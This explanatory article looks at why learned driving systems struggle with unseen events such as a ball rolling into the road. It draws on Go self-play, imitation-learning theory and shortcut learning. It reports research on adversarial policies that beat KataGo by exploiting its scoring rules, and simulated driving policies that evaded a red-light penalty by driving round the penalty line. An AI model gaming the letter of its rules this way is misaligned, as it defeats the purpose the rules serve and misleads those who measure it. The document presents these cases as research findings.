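# Why learned driving systems struggle with events absent from their training data

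## The ball in the road and how a driving system is built

An automated driving system consists of the sensors and software that steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle with nobody at the controls. Engineers write some of the software by hand and train the rest. To train a model, they collect recordings of driving and adjust the model until its output on the recorded scenes is close to what a human driver did or what a human labeller marked in the picture. These models handle ordinary traffic well but do worse with events missing from their recordings. A common example is a ball rolling into the road. A human driver slows down because a child may be running after it, but a model may have no recording from which to learn this.

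### From the ball to the brake

A driver gets from the ball to the brake pedal in about a second and hardly notices the steps. Written out, they look something like this:

1. A round thing rolls out from between two parked cars.
2. It is a ball, and balls do not set off by themselves, so somebody kicked or dropped it a moment ago.
3. On a street of houses that somebody is quite likely a child, and children run after balls without looking.
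4. The child, if there is one, is behind the parked cars near the place where the ball came out, and will appear very soon.
5. Easing off costs a few seconds. Carrying on could cost a life. So ease off now.

Even a perfect camera would record only the ball, because the kick is already over and the child is behind a car. The child has not run into the road and may never do so.

Slowing down early can prevent a collision that fast reactions alone would not. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, a driver who takes one second to react covers 13.4 metres before braking. Hard braking on a dry road then slows the car by about 7 metres per second every second, so it reaches the child at about 28 mph. With the same reaction time and braking, a driver who has already eased down to 20 mph stops after 14.7 metres, just short of the child. A computer that reacts in a fifth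 of a second at 30 mph does far better than the driver at that speed, but it still needs 15.5 metres to stop, so its faster reactions make up for much of the missing foresight but not all of it.

A clip that the robotaxi company Waymo posted in 2025 shows how much learned driving systems can do. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* (2025), a couple of small dogs chase a ball out from behind parked vehicles, children run after the dogs, and the car brakes sharply when the first dog appears. The outcome is good, but it is weak evidence of foresight, because on this account the car braked for a dog its sensors had already detected, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the ball had changed the car's plan.

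### Where the example comes from

A child chasing a ball into the road was a familiar example in road safety long before anyone tried to automate a car. In October 1934 a New Zealand newspaper, The Press (1934), printed a poster from the British National "Safety First" Association that showed two children running for a ball in front of an oncoming vehicle.

Learner drivers still meet the ball and the child in their theory tests. In a British practice question on the site Mock Theory Test, the learner is driving past parked cars when a ball bounces out ahead. The sensible answer is to slow down and be ready to stop for children, although the question doesn't mention any. DrivingTests.co.nz has almost the same question for New Zealand and explains that a child might run after the ball. In the German version, which ClickClickDrive reproduces, the learner must brake because "the principle of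 trust" does not apply. That principle lets road users assume that others will follow the rules, but a ball in a residential street is a reason not to assume this.

The example had entered the debate about self-driving cars by 2012, when it appeared in *Self-driving cars*, a study by KPMG and the Center for Automotive Research. MotorwayAmerica's *Study finds self-driving cars may spell dramatic change in auto industry* (2012) dates the study to 7 August of that year. According to the study, people combine memories with what they sense to anticipate what comes next, so a person who saw a ball might expect a child. *Self-driving cars* states, "Artificial intelligence cannot yet provide that level of inferential thinking." An engineer at the parts maker Continental told the researchers that the algorithms would have to replace "over 16 years of human learning". The study oddly listed this problem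 among the limits of sensor-based perception, although better sensors would not have shown the child either.

In *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem*, the risk scholar John Adams quotes the 2012 remark and considers it out of date. He thinks programming a car to anticipate the child is easy, and programming the response is the tricky part. The response is indeed tricky, because someone has to decide how far the car should slow down, and for how long, if no child comes. Adams is also right that anticipation is easy in the case of balls, since any programmer can add the rule "if there is a ball, expect a child". But that rule covers only balls, and somebody would have to think separately of the kite, the runaway pram and the dog trailing its lead.

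The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up that wider problem in an essay on common sense. It first appeared in Aeon in 2019, according to Mitchell's list *Essays and Book Reviews*, and The Next Web reprinted it in 2021 as *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can*. Mitchell doubts that more training data or more explicit rules will solve the problem. In Mitchell's view, cars lack general knowledge about the world that they can apply in circumstances nobody prepared them for. The ball is one of the essay's examples, and another is a driver who steers round broken glass but drives straight at a flock of pigeons, knowing that the pigeons will leave. Braking for everything strange is also dangerous. Self-driving cars braked for things no human would stop for, and the drivers behind ran into them. Mitchell gives this as their most common type of accident at the time.

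The link between a ball in the road and a child running after it is among the best-documented facts about driving. It has appeared in posters, theory tests and handbooks for ninety years, and in articles about self-driving cars since 2012. It remains a common example in research, and *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses it to explain what it means by social commonsense. Mitchell argues that attempts to write common sense down for machines have failed partly because much of what people know is unwritten and even unconscious. That may be true of how glass and pigeons behave, but it fits poorly with such a widely recorded example.

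A sensor recording of the same event shows a small round patch crossing a few dozen video frames and a dip in the car's speed. Nothing in the file connects the two, and if no child came, the recording contains no child. The theory-test answer gives the missing reason in one sentence. A model trained on large amounts of text has therefore very probably encountered the ball and the child many times, while a model trained only on driving may have encountered them rarely or never, and without the explanation. This also makes the ball a rather easy exam question for a model whose training text included the answer, so a correct answer is weak evidence of how the model would handle hazards that no handbook mentions.

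The British driving test includes an exercise closer to what a car has to do. In the *Hazard perception test*, candidates watch 14 video clips and score points for spotting each "developing hazard" as soon as it begins. The official definition is something that would cause the driver to act, for instance by changing speed or direction. A parked car does not count, but once its indicator begins to flash, the candidate should be paying attention. Researchers use the term "precursor" for an early sign like this, which is visible while the hazard itself is still hidden. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) trains a model to go from the precursor to the hidden hazard and then to a response.

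### The parts of a driving system

Developers commonly divide driving into stages. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) lists four problems: perceiving and modelling the surroundings, finding the car's position and building a map, planning a path, and controlling the motion. Most designs add a prediction stage between perception and planning. Tracing the ball through these stages shows where the system fails to anticipate the child who may be following it.

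A driving system starts with its sensors. Cameras supply colour and detail, and radar measures distance and speed even in fog. Many cars add lidar, which measures the distance to surfaces with laser pulses. If its beams are a tenth of a degree apart, two or three of them land across the width of a football 50 metres away, which is enough to detect an object but not to identify it. Lidar used to be expensive. The unit on Google's test car cost $70,000, according to KPMG and the Center for Automotive Research.

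Perception turns these signals into a list of objects, each with a position, a size, a speed and usually a category such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. If the developers included no category for balls, the software may list the ball as an unnamed obstacle or discard it as noise. Prediction then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. It predicts that the ball will roll across the lane and out of it, but makes no prediction about the child, who is not on the list. Planning compares possible paths and chooses the one with the best balance of safety, legality, comfort and progress. Because the ball should be out of the lane before the car arrives, planning chooses to continue straight at the same speed. Control converts this path into commands for the steering, motor and brakes.

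Every stage has worked correctly here, but the car has still done the wrong thing. The fault lies in what the stages pass to one another. Engineers can fix it only for cases they have thought of, for example by having the planner treat the gap between parked cars as if it might contain a pedestrian.

An end-to-end model replaces the hand-built stages with one trained network that takes in sensor data and outputs a planned path. Engineers call any function from what the car senses to what it does next a policy. They often train it by imitation learning, which means adjusting the network until it reproduces the recorded actions of human or expert drivers. In symbols, the policy π maps an observation o to an action π(o), and training looks for the π that minimizes the average gap between π(o) and the driver's recorded action. The network doesn't have to reduce the scene to a list of objects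 first, so in principle anything in the picture can affect the driving, including a ball that no engineer thought to name. If human drivers in the recordings slowed for balls, the network could learn to do the same. If the recordings hold few balls or none, nothing in the training pushes it to slow for them. In either case, engineers have no explicit rule they can read to find out whether the network learned to slow down.

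### Data, tests and the places where cars may drive

Training data are the recordings plus any labels people have added, such as a box around each cyclist at a junction. The training distribution is the mix of situations the data come from, including how often each occurs. A fleet recording in Phoenix gets a lot of dry road and bright sun, some rain and almost no snow. For a model trained on those recordings, a street with snow-covered lane markings is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything likely to occur in that mix. The same street would be routine for a model trained in Oslo, so whether an event is new depends on the model as well as the event.

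Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common, such as a mattress on the motorway or a loose horse. Some of these events do appear in the training data, but the model may still not learn to handle them. Training minimises the average error across all clips, and if a model gets only five clips in a million wrong, correcting them would barely lower that average.

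Averages can also hide a model's failure to respond to the ball in testing. In an open-loop test, engineers compare the model's planned path with what the driver in a recording did. Suppose the driver saw a ball and slowed from 30 to 20 mph over three seconds, while the model planned to continue at 30. The two paths end up less than seven metres apart, which barely changes the average over thousands of uneventful clips. The model's plan also has no effect on the next frame, which shows the car where the human driver put it. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, in a simulator or on a real road, and its actions affect what happens next. If it doesn't slow for the ball, it reaches the gap between the parked cars at 30 mph, and the child may be there.

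Developers also limit the situations their cars can encounter. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of places, speeds and weather in which it is approved to operate, such as one city's streets in any weather except heavy snow. These domains are growing fast for driverless services. Alphabet's Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and expanded further in late October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California alone, its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that September, about 51,000 a day, according to the regulator's figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

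### Four kinds of novelty

"New to the model" covers several different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

- A new object is a thing of which the training data hold no example, such as a grand piano that has fallen off a lorry.
- In a new arrangement the objects are familiar and their combination is not. A truck carries a load of traffic lights down the motorway. Each one looks like a traffic light, and none of them governs the road.
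- New behaviour comes from other people. Drivers turn round on a motorway and come back against the traffic, because there is a fire ahead.
- Sometimes the scene calls for a new action. A police officer waves the car over the pavement to get it past a crash. The model may recognise the officer, the gesture and the pavement, and still have no recording in which a driver mounted one.

The ball in the road is mostly a case of familiar things in a new arrangement. Software that flags unknown objects would not help much, because the model already knows what a ball is. It has also seen every driver in the recordings slow down routinely, but it has not learned to connect the ball with slowing down. Other events are harder to classify. The snowman in the title of Mitchell's essay is a new object for a model with no snow in its training data. A model trained on plenty of snow and plenty of pedestrians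 has a different difficulty, because the snowman is shaped like a person at the roadside but will never step out.

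## What separates Go, a closed world, from driving, an open one

Go is a closed world, meaning that known rules fix every possible state, move and outcome. The board only ever holds black stones, white stones and empty points, so a program that plays Go never encounters a new kind of object. Driving is an open world, in which objects, behaviour and situations can turn up that nobody listed in advance. For example, a driving model may encounter its first snowman long after its training has ended.

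### The rules of Go

Go has several rulebooks. Programmers like the version that Tromp and Taylor, in *The game of Go*, boil down to ten short rules. In slightly different words:

1. Two players, Black and White, share a square grid of 19 by 19 points.
2. Every point is black, white or empty.
3. A point "reaches" a colour if a path of neighbouring points, all matching the starting point, leads from it to that colour. Diagonal neighbours do not count.
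4. Clearing a colour means emptying all its points that do not reach an empty point.
5. The grid starts empty, Black goes first, and the players take turns.
6. A player may pass or move, but no move may bring back an earlier arrangement of the whole grid.
7. To move, a player colours an empty point, clears the opponent's colour and then clears their own.
8. Two passes in a row end the game.
9. Players score a point for each stone they have on the grid and for each empty point that reaches their colour alone.
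10. The higher score wins, and equal scores are a tie.

*Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* notes that White usually gets a bonus, often 7.5 points, to make up for moving second. The half point rules out ties.

Go tournaments need additional rules, and Taylor mentions ones for clocks, ambiguously placed stones and physical disturbances of the board. Even Go is an open world when people play it on a table, because a cat can walk across the board. A program that plays inside a computer never faces such physical disturbances.

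The ten rules give such a program a great deal to learn from. Each of the 361 points can be in one of three conditions, so there are 3^361 ways to colour the grid, or about 10^172. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives the same number of states for the game. Nobody could list them all, but a short program can check whether any given grid is among them. A player never has more than 362 options, counting the pass. The rules also work as a perfect simulator, because a computer that applies them gets exactly the position that would arise in a real game. Every finished game has a definite result. Practice takes only computing time, so the program can lose a million games without hurting anyone.

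### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The research company DeepMind used all of these advantages in AlphaGo Zero. An earlier program, AlphaGo, had studied human expert games before it beat a world champion. Silver, Schrittwieser and Simonyan, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, describe a successor that began with the rules and a network of random numbers, and then repeated the following loop:

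1. The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability p for each move. The other is a value v between −1 and 1, an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program searches ahead through a tree of possible continuations. At every position in the tree it follows the move with the highest Q + c·p·√N/(1 + n). Here Q is the average value found so far after that move, n is how often the search has tried the move, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant. The formula favours moves that have turned out well, and also moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried.
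3. After 1,600 of these runs, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program picks its move according to how often the search tried each one. It stores those shares, w, as a better opinion than the network's first guess.
4. The same network plays both sides to the end of the game. The rules then supply the winner, which the program records as z = 1 or z = −1.
5. Training adjusts the network to make (z − v)² − Σ w·log p as small as possible, along with a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value towards the true result. The second pulls the move probabilities towards what the search preferred.
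6. The improved network plays the next batch of games. Its searches are now better, so they give it better moves to imitate.

After about three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero played the champion-beating AlphaGo 100 times and won every game.

The loop relies on the rules at two points. They ensure that the many future positions searched in step 2 are all correct, and that the result in step 4 is always right. If the simulator had applied the rules incorrectly, the network would have become very good at a different game.

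### The same properties on a street

Driving has no list of possible states. In 1978 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter described the closed-world assumption, under which anything a database does not list as true counts as false. People read an airline timetable this way when they see no Tuesday flight from Oslo to Lima and conclude that there isn't one. The assumption is safe for a record of a Go board, but it fails for a car's list of detected objects. The planner that drove on past the rolling ball had no child on its list, so it behaved as if none were there. It helps if engineers mark the space behind a parked van as unseen instead of empty, but they still have to decide what might come out of it.

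A world can be closed even when parts of it are hidden. In the board game Stratego, players cannot see the identities of their opponent's pieces, but they know which pieces the game includes. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) lists Stratego among the games in which programs have reached expert human level by playing against themselves. A car that allows for a pedestrian behind every van faces a similar problem. A runaway pram or a loose horse is harder to handle because it may not be among the possibilities the car was built to consider.

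The car's own moves are the part of driving most like Go, since its maker knows how far it can steer and how hard it can brake. The consequences of those moves are less certain. Nobody can list all the conditions under which an action succeeds, which John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, called the qualification problem. In a 1980 paper, he gave the example of a rowing boat, which will get people across a river if it has oars, the oars are whole and they fit the rowlocks, and any reader can think of another condition to add. Likewise, braking stops a car unless the road is icy or covered in wet leaves or spilt diesel. A Go move has only two conditions for being legal, that the point is empty and that the resulting arrangement of stones has not occurred before.

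McCarthy had hand-written logical rules in mind, and a learned policy doesn't need such a list. But it can learn about ice only if ice appears in its recordings or its simulator.

In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, and most successes of self-play have come in games of this kind, as *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* points out. Drivers, by contrast, mostly want to get past each other and reach their destinations, and they rely on shared habits to do so. When two cars meet in a narrow street, the drivers have to settle who backs up, and copies of a single network trained by self-play can settle it in a way no human driver would expect. *SPACeR* (2025) names this drift from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

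A drive also lacks the clear result that a game of Go has. A car that passes a row of parked vans at 40 mph and hits nobody has the same clean record as one that slowed down. Researchers therefore have to invent a score, and their scores differ. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) tested one policy on several standard benchmarks, including CARLA, which penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, and nuPlan, which doesn't penalize it at all.

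A driving system cannot learn by crashing a real car a million times, so it has to practise in a simulator. A traffic simulator contains only what its programmers put there or what somebody recorded.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs' victims

Go shows that a learned system can be unsafe even in a closed world. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learns by much the same loop as AlphaGo Zero. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker solely to beat it. The attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and while searching ahead it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Otherwise it had to play by the normal rules.

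The first attacker exploited rule 9. It took one corner and left a few stones scattered in the large area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them, but under the rules as written, the empty points around them reach both colours and score for neither side. KataGo passed too early, the attacker also passed, and the attacker won on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

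The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained a new attacker, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often the estimate drops only one move before the capture. The new attacker otherwise plays badly and loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

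KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked the resulting networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and tried two more defences. In one, attacker and defender took turns training for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The table gives the attackers' win rates. "Search" is the number of positions the defender examines before each move. Searching a few thousand positions already makes KataGo much stronger than any human.

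| Defender | Attack | Search | Attacker's wins | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo with ring practice, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo with ring practice, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
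| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring, by a new attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender won only 4% once that defender searched 4,096 positions. But each defence worked mainly against the attacks it had already faced. To a human the rings look like small variations on one idea, and a player who has understood one can deal with the others. The transformer also lost, so KataGo's type of network is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake, but they did not measure this.

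These win rates show that weaknesses exist but give little indication of how often they matter in ordinary play. People had used KataGo since 2019 without ever exploiting the ring, as far as Wang and colleagues know. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, later tested KataGo without an attacker. They set it against a solver that plays certain endgames perfectly. Starting from winning positions, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of games in one set and in all games in an easier set. On 22 difficult textbook problems, its strong network with a short search found a correct move 73.6% of the time. In one of these problems, a longer search was spent almost entirely on a losing move.

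Even with a complete set of rules, a perfect simulator and millions of games, a network may not learn the general idea. Some driving errors probably come from this ordinary failure to generalise, and would remain even if the street were a closed world.

### Self-play on simulated streets

However, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy entirely by self-play, with no recordings of human drivers. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One network of three million parameters controls every road user, and a second of the same size estimates how well they are doing during training. Each road user gets random destinations, a random size and its own mix of rewards for arriving, staying in lane and avoiding collisions, so some drive timidly and a few drive against the traffic. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about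 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000.

The policy then beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on them. In Waymax, which builds its scenes from recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers examined every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided five. The benchmark itself caused most of the others, for example by making another vehicle swerve into the car or starting the scene with a collision already under way. These results are strong evidence that a policy can learn ordinary traffic interactions without copying people, but weaker evidence about interactions with real people. The scenarios last only seconds, and a simple formula controls the speed of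 the other cars.

According to the paper, Gigaflow averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents in its own simulator, where the traffic was made up of copies of the same policy with their rewards set for safety. That figure is therefore not comparable to the American average of about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police.

Gigaflow leaves out most of what makes a street open:

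- It has no cameras or lidar. The policy receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, which, as *Pictura* (2026) points out, hardly any sensor on a car could supply.
- Every road user is a box between 0.8 and 7 metres long, and a stationary obstacle is a vehicle that does not move. A football is about 22 centimetres across, so Gigaflow has nothing that small.
- Pedestrians steer and accelerate like little cars.
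- Nothing explicitly blocks the view. The policy simply sees no more than the 20 nearest road users.
- The simulator detects collisions but does not work out what happens after one.

The training simulation does include some surprises, but its programmers thought of them in advance. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. In CARLA, 20% of the policy's recorded infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road from the pavement. The researchers blame the benchmark, because these pedestrians and cyclists do not react to anything, and argue that a policy could avoid them only by memorizing that particular test. That criticism of CARLA is fair, but a child running after a ball can enter a real road in much the same way. A real street does often give some warning.

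*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) shows how much depends on details of the simulated world. The team trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Early versions took sharp bends faster than any real car could, because the simulator had no limit on tyre grip, and the team had to add one. Their policies scored about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's main test routes, against Gigaflow's 93. Their models were ten times smaller and trained on different maps, so the gap does not refute the earlier result.

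The simulator used to train the Tartu policies marked a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any car that crossed it. Some cars learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive round the end of the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the rest arose because CARLA and the training simulator define running a red light differently. The early-passing trick in Go also exploits the letter of the rules, but in Go those rules determine who wins.

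Other researchers are addressing Gigaflow's gaps. *SHRED* (2026) gives pedestrians and cyclists their own ways of moving, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies on images instead of lists of positions. Self-play may matter less on roads than it did in Go. *DriveZero* (2026) had one policy control the car and up to ten other vehicles during training, and found no consistent advantage over training the car alone, even with twice as many training updates.

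### New arrangements and new parts

Every ring that beat KataGo consisted of ordinary stones. Rings vary in length, in the space they enclose and in whether the stones inside can survive, and these features combine into far more cases than KataGo has trained on. Once somebody has found a ring that beats KataGo, a programmer can set it up in a simulator, have the program play it out thousands of times and get the true winner each time. A defence learned this way may not work against the next ring, but the simulator can reproduce that ring too.

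Gigaflow does the same for traffic. Nobody scripted blocked lanes in training, but its cars learned to merge around them because a blocked lane is just a new arrangement of the boxes and road already in the simulator. A mattress on the motorway will never appear, however long the simulator runs, unless somebody thinks to add one and decides how it slides, whether a car can safely drive over it and what the drivers behind will do.

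The ball in the road is an in-between case. Balls and children are familiar, and a programmer who thought of them could add both to a simulator. But the pedestrians in Gigaflow only travel to their destinations and try not to get hit, so none of them would run after a ball if one were added.

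## What a model learns from recorded human driving

Most end-to-end driving models learn mainly by imitating recordings of expert drivers. A recording shows what the driver did at each moment but not why, so a model may learn to use any cue that happens to predict the driver's action. When something new appears on the road, that cue may be missing or misleading.

### The training objective

Imitation learning starts with N recorded moments. For moment i, the recording contains an observation oᵢ, such as the camera images, and the driver's action aᵢ. Training searches a family of policies Π, usually all possible settings of one network's weights, for

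π̂ = argmin over π in Π of (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ)

Here ℓ, the loss, is the gap between the policy's action and the driver's, and "argmin" means the policy with the smallest average loss. The loss can be simple. SimLingo, a research model that drives from one front camera, plans a row of points along the road. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) gives SimLingo's loss as the distance between those points and the expert's, plus a similar term for how fast the car moves along them.

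Policies A and B are identical except that A slows down for balls. If none of the N moments contains a ball, their average losses are equal, because every term in the sum is the same for both. Collecting another million moments without a ball would not change this.

Factors outside the formula, such as the network's design and its random starting weights, help determine which of the two training produces. The result often handles small differences well. A network trained on thousands of pedestrians will usually brake for one in an unfamiliar coat, because most of the picture is still familiar. But the network also produces a path for pictures unlike any it was trained on, and unless engineers add a separate warning signal, those paths look the same as ones based on ten thousand examples.

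### How small mistakes build up

The average in the formula covers only the situations the expert got into. Good drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so the recordings contain few moments when the car is about to scrape the kerb and has to steer back. If a policy drifts towards the kerb, it soon has hardly any examples to follow, so its next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive and ε the chance that the policy makes a wrong decision in a situation from the expert's own driving. Each decision costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Then

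J(π) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

Take ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, the policy would make 0.1 of them on average. The bound allows 10, a hundred times as many.

The square comes from multiplying the number of chances to make a first mistake by the number of later decisions that this mistake can make wrong. A policy that never recovers gets every decision wrong after its first mistake. It has a 9.5% chance of making a mistake somewhere in the 100 decisions. When it does, about half the drive remains on average, so the expected number of mistakes is 4.9, roughly half the bound. At T = 1,000 the bound equals the total number of decisions, so it guarantees nothing.

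Real policies often recover, so the bound describes a worst case. But current models still run into situations that are missing from their training data. Zhong and colleagues compared SimLingo's training data with its own driving in a simulator, measuring how much time was left before a collision if everyone kept moving as they were. SimLingo got into situations with much less time left than those its expert had recorded, and collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes.

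Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy, Dataset Aggregation or DAgger:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, so that it gets into the situations its own mistakes lead to.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
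5. Repeat from step 2 several times, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

With enough rounds, the extra cost falls from εT² to about uεT plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the policies got into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few decisions, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to the length of the drive. If nobody can undo the mistake, as when the car runs over a child, u may be as large as T, and the advantage is lost.

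Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and on playing Super Mario Bros., where it beat earlier methods. Driving researchers run DAgger in simulators, with a computer program as the expert. Zhong and colleagues examined moments shortly before a collision and found that in roughly 30% of them, the expert's plan would not have prevented it. The program mainly braked in its lane, even when only swerving would have helped. It also had information about things outside the view of SimLingo's camera, and a model that copies such an expert learns to react to things its camera doesn't show. The team therefore let the expert swerve and narrowed its view to match SimLingo's.

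DAgger fills in the situations that a policy's own mistakes create, but it adds no balls to a simulator that has none.

For over a decade, many researchers took the quadratic growth to be a basic weakness of learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that it is avoidable under these conditions:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss, which adds up log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action.
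- The family Π contains the expert's own policy.
- One set of weights makes the decision at every step of the drive.
- The expert is deterministic, so the same situation always produces the same action.

The extra cost is then at most 8T · log(2|Π|/δ)/n, which has a factor of T rather than T². Here n is the number of recorded drives, |Π| is the number of policies in the family, and δ is the small chance that the guarantee fails.

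The proof counts whole drives instead of single decisions. The policy and the expert face the same situations until the policy first departs from the expert's choice, so the share of drives with a departure is the same whichever of them is driving. A drive with a departure can contain at most T mistakes, one per decision. If the policy departs from the expert on 0.1% of 100-decision drives, the expected number of mistakes is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The older bound is still correct when only the policy's error rate per decision is known. Foster and colleagues showed that the logarithmic loss controls the error rate per drive, however long the drives are. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators did not get worse with longer runs.

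Recorded human driving meets these conditions poorly. Two people facing the same gap in traffic may choose differently, and so may one person on different days. Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth can be unavoidable in the worst case when experts vary like this. Drivers also hear sirens and notice things the cameras miss, so a policy that works from camera images may be unable to match them. Foster and colleagues expect learning from recordings to remain unstable in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture. All these bounds compare the policy with the expert on the same kinds of drive, so they do not cover events absent from the recordings.

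### Cues that are not reasons

Even in situations that the recordings cover well, a policy can pick the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees both the dashboard and the road learns to brake when the light is on. This matches the recordings very well, because the light is on in nearly every frame in which the driver is braking. When the policy drives by itself, it does not brake, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for a pedestrian in front of the car instead, and drives well.

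The paper calls this causal misidentification, and its sign is that extra information makes the driving worse. It cites another team's results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that could see where the car had been over the last few moments predicted held-out recordings better than one that could not. When driving in the game, however, it covered only about half the distance and averaged 6.49 collisions against the other's 3.38, although the numbers varied widely between runs. This is probably because cars mostly carry on doing what they were just doing, so copying the recent past gives the right answer in almost every recorded frame but fails when the car has to start braking.

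It is generally impossible to tell from recordings alone which cues cause a driver's actions. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs. They then compared subsets, either by letting the network act with each one or by asking an expert about the situations in which the subsets led to the most disagreement, and kept the subset that worked best.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the more general problem of shortcuts, which are rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail when conditions change. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a network can find cows by looking for grass, and it will miss a cow on a beach. In another example from the paper, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or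 bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, so it sorted new pictures with the same layout easily but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved.

Developers often test a model on examples randomly held out from the same dataset it was trained on. Those examples contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so a model that relies on these shortcuts still passes the test. Some researchers think that much larger datasets still contain many shortcuts.

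### What PlanT 2.0 learned from its expert

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, searched for shortcuts in a driving model by editing its input. PlanT 2.0 gets a list of nearby objects and their true positions instead of camera images, so the researchers could move or delete an object and see how the planned path changed. The model works in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a hand-written program that can read the true state of the simulated world. On Bench2Drive, a standard set of 220 short CARLA routes, it finished 83.8% without an infraction, which puts it among the best learned planners. The edits revealed several weaknesses:

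- PlanT 2.0 steers round construction sites because of their cones. When the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign in its lane, it planned to drive straight into the sign. When they moved the whole site to the opposite lane, it swerved anyway.
- To pass an obstacle, the expert turns out of its lane only when no traffic is coming. The researchers rotated the car by hand while other cars were approaching. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, as if the car's own angle showed that the road was clear.
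- The expert always changes lanes along nearly the same curve. If the car started too close to the obstacle for that curve, the model failed to steer more sharply and its path led to a collision.
- All the recordings show successful driving. After a crash, the model often tried to carry on and hit something else.

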